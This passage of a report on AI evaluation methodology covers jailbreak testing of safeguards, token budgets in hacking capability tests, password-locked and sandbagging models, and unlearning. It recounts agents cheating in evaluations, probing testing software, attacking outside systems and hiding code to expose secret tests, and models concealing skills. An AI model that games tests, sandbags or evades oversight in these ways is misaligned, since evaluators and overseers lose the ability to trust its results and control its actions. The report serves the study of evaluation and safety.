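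Most of those cases used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording of that answer. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked the answers for a telltale keyword. They looked only at substances for which no query in a test of 100 had reached a 50 percent chance of failure, and predicted correctly 75 percent of the time whether some query in the larger set would reach it.

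The chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment is harmful is harder to predict. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler method. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer, because small chances add up over many queries.

The method also applies to misalignment. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer under any of the prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, and 14 points on the questions where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. A multiple-choice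 answer may differ from what the model would do in a real task.

All these forecasts extend a test by a factor of at most 1,000, because Jones and colleagues needed the larger set of queries to check them. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the trend a thousand times further than anyone has checked. The forecasts also don't account for a real attacker's ability to change approach after each refusal.

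Jones and colleagues point out that an optimized direct search, by contrast, can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common behaviour if the search covers the wrong area.

### When every system fails

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses expert red-teamers to test the safeguards of leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, meaning an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. With these attacks they got answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For red-teaming, at least, this supports the hypothesis that a strong enough search makes any model look unsafe.

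There was already a theoretical reason to expect this. In 2023, Wolf and colleagues studied models that can be described as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part. They proved that if the ill-behaved part has some weight, however small, and the two parts produce text different enough to tell apart, then some sufficiently long prompt will make the ill-behaved part dominate. The theorem does not establish how much effort it takes to find that prompt. It also covers only the model, and many deployed systems have separate programs that monitor and block harmful exchanges.

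If every system fails, a failure no longer distinguishes good safeguards from bad ones. AISI therefore also measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known vulnerability still worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The times differed by a factor of about 40, but the finished attacks worked about equally well, so attack success rates would have shown almost no difference.

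The expert time needed to break a single system's safeguards can also vary with the type of request. AISI's testers often found it much easier to break a model on other kinds of harmful request than on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were quick to break. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers had put into their defences.

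The 40-fold difference comes from one timing per system, and such timings can vary a lot by luck. Suppose an expert has the same chance of succeeding in each minute, however long the search has already lasted. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in 1 case out of 43. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation. It is even less likely because a known attack worked on the first system, while the second needed a new one.

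The time an expert needs to break a system also depends on what other people have already discovered. Breaking the first system took only 10 minutes because someone else had done the difficult part and published it. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one, but a novice who obtains a finished attack can skip that work. If the second attack became public before the developer fixed the weakness, the time to break that system could also drop to minutes, with no change in the model.

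## The compute allowed per task: tests of dangerous capability

In a test of dangerous capability, the worrying result is that the agent succeeds, and a search is weak if it stops the agent too early. Evaluators often limit the agent to a set number of tokens per task, counting both what it reads and what it writes.

The agent uses these tokens in a loop of planning, issuing a command, reading the output and deciding what to try next. When the record of a run grows longer than the model can read at once, the software around the model can replace the older part with a summary, so a run can continue for tens of millions of tokens. An evaluator can use the token budget for one long run, which gives the agent room to explore and fix its mistakes, or for several shorter runs in parallel, any of which may happen to start well.

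Plotting success against the budget gives a capability curve:

success rate at t tokens = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) ÷ (all runs)

A run that succeeded within one million tokens also succeeded within ten million, so the score can only rise or stay flat as the token cap increases. The score at the evaluator's cap is therefore a lower bound on the score at any larger cap. If the score is still rising at the evaluator's cap, some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens.

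### What larger budgets revealed

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves at AISI for 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models produced between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of the models on five benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and added AISI's earlier records from two hacking benchmarks.

On the five main benchmarks, each model got ten runs per task and could submit up to 999 answers in each run. In five runs, the feedback confirmed only that an answer had been saved. In the other five, it showed whether the answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. The table compares evaluators' usual budget with the largest budget in the study. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

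| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics, 12 tasks) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work, 86 tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, 100 tasks) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering, 100 tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
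| HealthBench (medical advice, 100 tasks) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible mainly because the largest budget was only 37 percent above the usual one. All six models were still improving when they reached that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, starts from a lower budget and reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

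The hacking results matter most for safety. One of the two benchmarks is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must exploit security weaknesses to find a hidden string of characters. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks of this kind were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million. AISI first reported the 8 percent figure in March 2026, in a study with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. A run with the full 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

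The other hacking benchmark is a single long task called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A cap on compute hurts performance on long tasks first. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long took five to ten times as many tokens, though tasks varied widely around this trend.

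### Time horizons depend on the budget

Evaluators often summarize an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a chosen reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI estimated that the leading models' hacking horizon at 80 percent reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The 14 hours is probably an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 the longest task in the set was 12 hours long and only six tasks lasted eight hours or more. Tokens were also not the only constraint on these models. If they were, and the tokens needed grow no faster than the length of the task, a budget 20 times as large should lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold, but the increase was about sevenfold. Still, a larger budget clearly lengthens the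 horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which put one OpenAI model's horizon at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, at a reliability of 50 percent.

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be advancing. AISI had estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubles every five months on the small budget doubles about every three months on the large one. This is because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed cap hides more of each new model's ability.

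AISI nevertheless keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens to track the trend. AISI explains that without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps results comparable over the years. A low cap can therefore be better than a high one for ranking models, even though it is worse for ruling out a danger.

### Where extra compute does little

On HealthBench, all six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent writing a program can run it, read the error message and try again, but it gets no such feedback when writing medical advice.

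But the plateau on HealthBench applies only to longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run on the full budget with ten runs with a tenth of the budget each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. For this comparison, they counted a HealthBench reply as a solution if it scored above the median.

| Benchmark | Solved, one long run | Solved, ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
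| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Some of the gain on HealthBench may be noise. On replies where two stronger judges agreed, the study's automated judge scored more than 0.2 too high in 17 percent of cases and more than 0.2 too low in 18 percent, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They do in an average, but when one good score in ten runs is enough, false alarms accumulate, as they do in red-teaming. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the judge accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check. On the other three benchmarks, splitting the budget helped only near the largest budgets tested, since each short run needs enough tokens to make progress.

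The best way to divide a budget may change as it grows. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens each on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where software scores every attempt. They compared long runs with a simple yardstick. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so:

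chance that the first side has the best attempt = n ÷ (n + m)

A search with ten times as many attempts therefore beats the smaller search 10 times out of 11, whatever the problem. Some of the agents' long runs at first improved faster than this as the budget grew. By the largest budgets all of them improved more slowly, so further tokens would have been better used for fresh starts. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions that shared 100 million tokens did better than one long session or ten short ones. Their lead over the single session corresponds to winning about 82 percent of comparisons. Two evaluators who both report "100 million tokens" may thus have run searches of quite different strength.

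Parallel runs are also less useful if nobody can tell which one succeeded. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 problems. When the model read its three programs and picked one, 376 of the 500 final choices were correct. When the program that scored best on the problem's example cases was chosen instead, 453 were correct. But in 61 cases the model had returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program would have been correct. That leaves a difference of only 16 for better selection to explain.

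More compute can even lower a score if it changes how the agent works. In Yang and colleagues' study, one model's success rate on 160 tasks in simulated apps fell from 49 to 34 percent when it reviewed its progress after every two steps. A capability curve cannot fall as compute increases within one procedure, but a different procedure that uses more compute may still score lower.

### Whether an attacker would get the same feedback

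If the high scores at large budgets depend on feedback from the evaluator's answer key, they exaggerate what an attacker could do, because an attacker doesn't have the key.

The effect of feedback in McFadyen and colleagues' study varied by benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded. The runs without feedback still relied on the answer key, because the evaluator gave credit if any of a run's answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in these runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

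AISI ran its hacking tests only with feedback, so the data cannot show how much of the 8 percent, or of the longer horizon, depends on it, though the effect may be small. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can verify the result, as when code runs or fails to run. A hacker can usually tell whether a password works or a file has arrived, but someone who follows a model's advice in a biology laboratory may wait days for a result and then not know which step went wrong. Gains from quick and reliable feedback are therefore a better guide to hacking than to biological weapons.

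A real hacker faces a different obstacle, which is that failed attempts can attract attention. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. In a constructed example, suppose that each attempt on a defended network has a 1 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out. Then:

chance of success before detection = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17 percent

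This is the most the attacker can achieve on that network, even with an unlimited budget. On an undefended network, an attacker with the same 1 percent chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed in the end.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that evaluators now need tests against active defenders because agents have outgrown simpler settings. They concede that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. There is some evidence that the test setting matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the OpenAI model showed advanced skills on widely used kinds of software but had clear limitations against hardened targets, and it performed worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long time.

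### Alternatives to a score at one budget

In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published a survey of ways to report capability when scores depend on spending. The usual choice, a score at a fixed budget, is adequate if scores level off early as spending rises. METR describes several options for cases where they do not.

An evaluator can report the level at which the score stops rising as compute per task increases. This suits a threat model with a well-funded attacker, but no such level exists if the score keeps rising.

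Another option is to fix the score and report the cost of reaching it, which suits a threat model that specifies a budget. The attackers described in the EU code can spend up to one million euros on an operation. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so that budget would pay for roughly 100,000 runs, compared with the five or ten AISI makes per task. If a model never reaches the chosen score, there is no finite cost to report.

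When scores show no sign of levelling off, an evaluator can report the returns to expenditure, meaning how much the score rises with each doubling or tenfold increase in spending. AISI's finding that each doubling adds about the same number of points is an example. Two models with the same score at 2.5 million tokens can have very different returns, and the one with higher returns is more dangerous in the hands of an attacker with a large budget.

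All these measures require an accurate curve, but METR warns that curves are hard to measure. An agent may work differently if it knows its budget, so the first million tokens of a long run may not be equivalent to a run capped at one million. The cost should include any experiments the agent runs as well as its tokens.

Noise can make a curve rise when nothing has improved. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training times vary a little by chance, and the curve recorded the best time so far, so luck could only push it upwards. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, neither was faster than the program they had started from. Two newer models made real improvements, though smaller than their curves had suggested.

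### The minimum informative budget

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its tests by raising the budget until a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve, stops growing. Below that budget, a low score could be due either to a weak model or to a test that ended too soon. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, which excludes single lucky successes.

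To decide whether a curve has flattened, they measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They call the curve flat if its slope is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in compute, so the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, a flat curve allows at most one new success in 500 runs. With the 12 FrontierMath tasks, it allows none. One lucky or unlucky run can therefore decide whether a model is judged to have plateaued.

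A flat curve can also mislead if the task is long and the score is pass or fail. On The Last Ones, every model's curve for complete attacks would be flat at zero up to 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would see a plateau. AISI avoids this by also counting how many of the 32 steps each agent completes.

A budget that was large enough for one model may be too small for its successor. Until late 2025, according to AISI, extra tokens rarely changed the results of hacking tests because many models soon got stuck. Newer models then made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. An evaluator who had worked out a sufficient budget in early 2025 would have needed to do so again within the year.

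AISI and Irregular also suggest a cheaper guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It falls at first as a larger budget allows the first successes, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to runs that never succeed. The lowest point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost. But at that point a further success still costs no more than the average one, so the capability curve is still rising and a score measured there remains a lower bound.

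### Genuine and false successes

If an agent completes a task by legitimate means after 50 million tokens, it has the capability, however many attempts failed first. This makes capability tests easier to interpret than the red-teaming example, in which a failure found after 10,000 attempts was only weak evidence of a bad model. A success in a capability test shows only that the model can do the task, and a strong search does not weaken that evidence. The verdict should still report what the success cost, because an attack that costs $10 is a more widespread threat than one that costs $1 million.

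A success must be genuine to show that a model has a dangerous capability. An agent with 999 tries could pass a multiple-choice exam by guessing, so McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Fine-tuning a model on the test tasks could teach it a skill it lacked. An agent can also cheat, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task.

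AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. All five models it analysed tried to cheat without being told to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the task, and probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had mistakenly set a task with no legitimate solution. The agent wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to break into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed, but this kind of cheating demonstrates some hacking skill, even if not the skill the task was meant to measure.

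Asking the models did not reliably reveal cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore uses another language model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read transcripts before publishing a capability result. AISI knows of no successful cheat in its published scores, but it accepts that the automated monitor may miss some attempts.

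Stronger searches may make the problem worse. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to cheat, and feedback on its answers gives it something to exploit. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and its estimated time horizon, at 50 percent reliability, depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

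| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

Counting the runs as failures probably makes the estimate too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval was then 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

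## Changing the model's weights: finding capabilities that prompts miss

A larger token budget gives a model more time to use its skills but doesn't change its weights, and some skills may stay hidden however long the run lasts. Suppose a developer trains a model to write bad code unless the prompt contains a certain string of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so an evaluator who tried a billion per second would need about 630 billion years to try them all. Until they found the right one, they would conclude that the model is bad at coding.

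Fine-tuning doesn't require guessing the string. A model turns an input into an output using its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A prompt changes only the input, whereas fine-tuning for a particular capability can optimize any part of the model, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out. Training on correct programs shifts the weights to make such programs more likely. If the model can already code, a small shift may be enough to make it do so without the string.

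### Hiding a skill behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding skills on purpose, because researchers knew of few natural examples. They trained a capable model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. In the programming task, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to code like one with 1 billion unless it was given the password. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password.

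Training many times on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their real ability, however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

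When a model was locked in both mathematics and programming, training it on 512 demonstrations from one subject usually restored its ability in the other, even if each subject had its own password. On the exam questions, the results varied more by subject. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not deliberately locked offered no easier way to remove the lock, because the lock had spread to that subject too.

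An evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can recognize a correct answer can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming. It worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever found a correct answer, which left almost no successes to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that researchers can train models to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly recovered the hidden skills.

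Locks that researchers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. On a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks small models had learned from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to remove as fine-tuned ones. A model that hides a skill for reasons of its own might be even harder to unlock.

### The sandbagging game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew in advance which of their models had a hidden skill, which an ordinary evaluator doesn't. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a contest at AISI in which evaluators had to find out which models were hiding skills. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its true capabilities. It may do so deliberately, or because training meant to remove a dangerous skill only suppressed it.

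A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when its tool descriptions were indented by four spaces instead of two. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small model padded with layers that did nothing.

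A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and judged only one of the five correctly. It accused Oak, which was sandbagging, but also accused all three innocent models, and it wrote that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only one fit for deployment. In a second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 percent. Its suspicion of Maple and Oak fell equally far, just enough to count as acquittals, but only Maple was innocent, so the team ended with two of the five correct.

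The table shows what each method found, including in checks that the researchers ran after the game.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Innocent models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar, raised some suspicion of Oak | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Missed Cedar, raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points | Some improved more than Cedar |
| Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar, missed Oak | False alarms, partly from double negatives |
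| Fine-tuning on one correct answer from the same test | Recovered both models' hidden skills | Some gained 10 points or more |
| Fine-tuning on a different test | Recovered Cedar's skills but not Oak's | One gained 10 points |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Recovered neither | No gains |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Raised scores by about 9 percent on average | Also raised scores where there was no sandbagging, by about 4 percent |

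The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train on the hacking test. One demonstration would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. Yew shows how much a verdict can depend on the evaluator's expectations. It was copied from a small model, the only model the blue team knew to be innocent and could use for comparison. Yew looked much larger than that model, so the team expected it to do better, and put the probability of sandbagging at 95 percent when it didn't. In an earlier trial game, where the innocent models had no planted habits, the team made no false accusations.

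Training a model not to refuse had worked in some earlier studies of password-locked models, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared training models not to refuse with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning on password-locked models. The methods involving fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to Jang and colleagues.

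Fine-tuning on the test itself measured the AISI models' capabilities well but was a poor way to tell whether the models had been hiding them. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team took this as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any underperformance, deliberate or not, instead of relying on detection. They tested only ten models across the two games, with a single blue team, so they give no general error rates.

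### Revealing a skill or teaching it

The main objection to these methods is that fine-tuning may teach a skill instead of revealing it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the difference matters for safety because an attacker may need very little data and compute to bring out a skill that a model already has, while teaching it a new one is harder.

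If a model does well after training on a few demonstrations, that doesn't prove it already had the skill. In the sandbagging game, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores, often to nearly 100 percent. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen. One demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the lock.

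Needing many demonstrations doesn't prove that a model lacked the skill, because each demonstration may provide little information. The exam questions in Greenblatt and colleagues' study took hundreds of demonstrations, but each answer was a single choice. With four options, an answer has at most 2 bits of information, far less than a computer program can contain.

Donoway and colleagues therefore count information instead of examples. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and an answer to which it gave 1/4 carries 2 bits. The evaluator adds up the bits in the training answers, measuring each one just before the model trains on it, and then subtracts the bits that the same number of new answers would carry after training:

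excess description length = (total bits in the n training answers) − n × (average bits per new answer after training)

In a constructed example, two models start by guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per answer. After training on 100 answers, both have a loss of 0.1 bits per answer. The first model reached that level after two answers, so its excess description length is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits. The second improved steadily over all 100 answers, and its loss averaged 0.45 bits above the final level, so its excess description length is 100 × 0.45 = 45 bits. Although their final scores are the same, the first model is much more likely to have had the skill already. If a model memorizes random answers, its excess description length is about zero, because memorizing them does not help with new questions.

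*Bits That Count* reports this difference in real language models. When a skill was already present, a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

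The measure can mislead if the model also has to learn how to present its answers. A model that learns to begin with "The answer is" improves quickly at first, whether or not it can answer the questions. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer. The result also depends on the training procedure, so an evaluator comparing two models should train both the same way.

An evaluator can also choose training data that doesn't contain the knowledge in question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this to test "unlearning", training meant to delete dangerous knowledge. They retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on others that it could not work out from the first group. For example, a model can't work out from the years of other historical events whether the World Health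 Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the model gets such facts right again, they must have still been in its weights. On facts from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88 percent of the level the original model reached after the same retraining, so the three unlearning methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

The most direct way to check whether retraining teaches a model new facts or recovers ones it already knew is to give the same training to a model known to lack them. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and trained a model that had never seen this data on some of the years. It scored at most 31 percent on the rest. The same kind of retraining took a model that had learned the birth years and then been trained to hide them from 35 to 83 percent on the years left out of the retraining, and teaching can't explain most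 of that gain.

This works for separate facts but not for general skills, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next. For skills, the comparison model shows how much improvement to expect from teaching and from ordinary gains in effort or format. In the sandbagging game, the small reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test after one demonstration, so the same gain in a suspect model would be weak evidence of sandbagging. The comparison is rough if the two models differ in size or training.

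Speed of recovery also needs a comparison. Deeb and Roger point out that if a skill returns after 500 training steps, the evaluator can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long the skill would take to teach from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives an idea of how long that can take. Its models never saw certain dangerous material during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and they resisted attempts to teach it to them for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Slow recovery doesn't prove that a skill is absent, though, because some techniques make fine-tuning harder while leaving the knowledge in place.

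### Fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights

It matters less whether fine-tuning reveals an existing capability or teaches a new one if attackers can do both. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them, and the developer can't take them back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that tests of such a release should include the changes a malicious user could feasibly make.

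Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI did this for the larger of the two models before releasing it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a computing budget of at least a million dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, they first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

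The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the estimated expert score of 20 percent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3, another OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in biology or hacking.

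Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking results. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several next steps, but neither added more than four points. The failure of several methods is better evidence of a real limit than the failure of one, although all of the methods used fairly basic tools.

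The fine-tuned model was generally the best open-weight model on the biology tests, but its rivals did not get the same fine-tuning. Part of its lead may therefore come from the stronger search for its capabilities, which makes the scores a poor ranking of the models. This does not undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little to the existing danger, because fine-tuning the rivals would probably have narrowed the lead.

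Even this search may have missed the worst case. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology material out of the model's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues concede that an attacker who pretrained the model further on that material might elicit more capability than they did.

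## What the search is told to look for: metamers and human perception

More attempts, more tokens and access to the weights all help an evaluator look harder for the same thing. In metamer studies, evaluators have also changed what they look for, and the verdict has changed with it even when the network and the amount of searching stayed the same.

These studies compare the invariances of a neural network with those of people. An invariance is a change in the input that makes no difference to the result. A person recognizes a chair from many angles and in different light, and a good image-recognition network does too. But the network may also have invariances that people lack, such as representing a photograph of a chair and a patch of coloured static almost identically.

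### How to make a metamer

To turn random noise into a metamer of a target photograph, researchers compare the network's activations for the two images at one layer. At each step, they calculate how a tiny change to each pixel of the noise would affect the difference between the activations, then adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so a match at one layer carries over to all later ones, including the network's final answer.

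Nanda and colleagues write the quantity that this search minimizes as:

loss(x) = ‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖ ÷ ‖g(xₜ)‖ + λ × R(x)

Here x is the image being adjusted, xₜ is the target, and g gives the activations at the chosen layer. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first term is the distance between the two sets of activations divided by the length of the target's activations. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.01 if the distance is 1 percent of that length.

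The regularizer, R(x), is a penalty on the image itself, for instance for being grainy, and λ sets its weight. If λ is 0.1, the search will accept a match that is worse by 0.01 if R falls by more than 0.1. A regularizer can therefore worsen the match as well as steer the search, so an evaluator has to check that the result is still a metamer.

### Late layers and human viewers

Feather, Durango and colleagues made metamers without a regularizer in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). They found some similarity to human perception in the early layers of image networks and none in the late layers.

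A larger study followed, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). It accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the target's far more closely than the activations of two random natural images match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the target the same label. People then sorted the images into 16categories such as "dog" and "chair". For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, people did worse on metamers generated from later layers, and at the latest layers they were close to guessing. Many of these images looked like noise. The pattern was the same for metamers from two speech-recognition networks, when people tried to identify a word from 793 possibilities.

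Feather and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the strange metamers. Networks that learned without category labels had metamers that were just as strange, and so did networks trained to rely less on texture.

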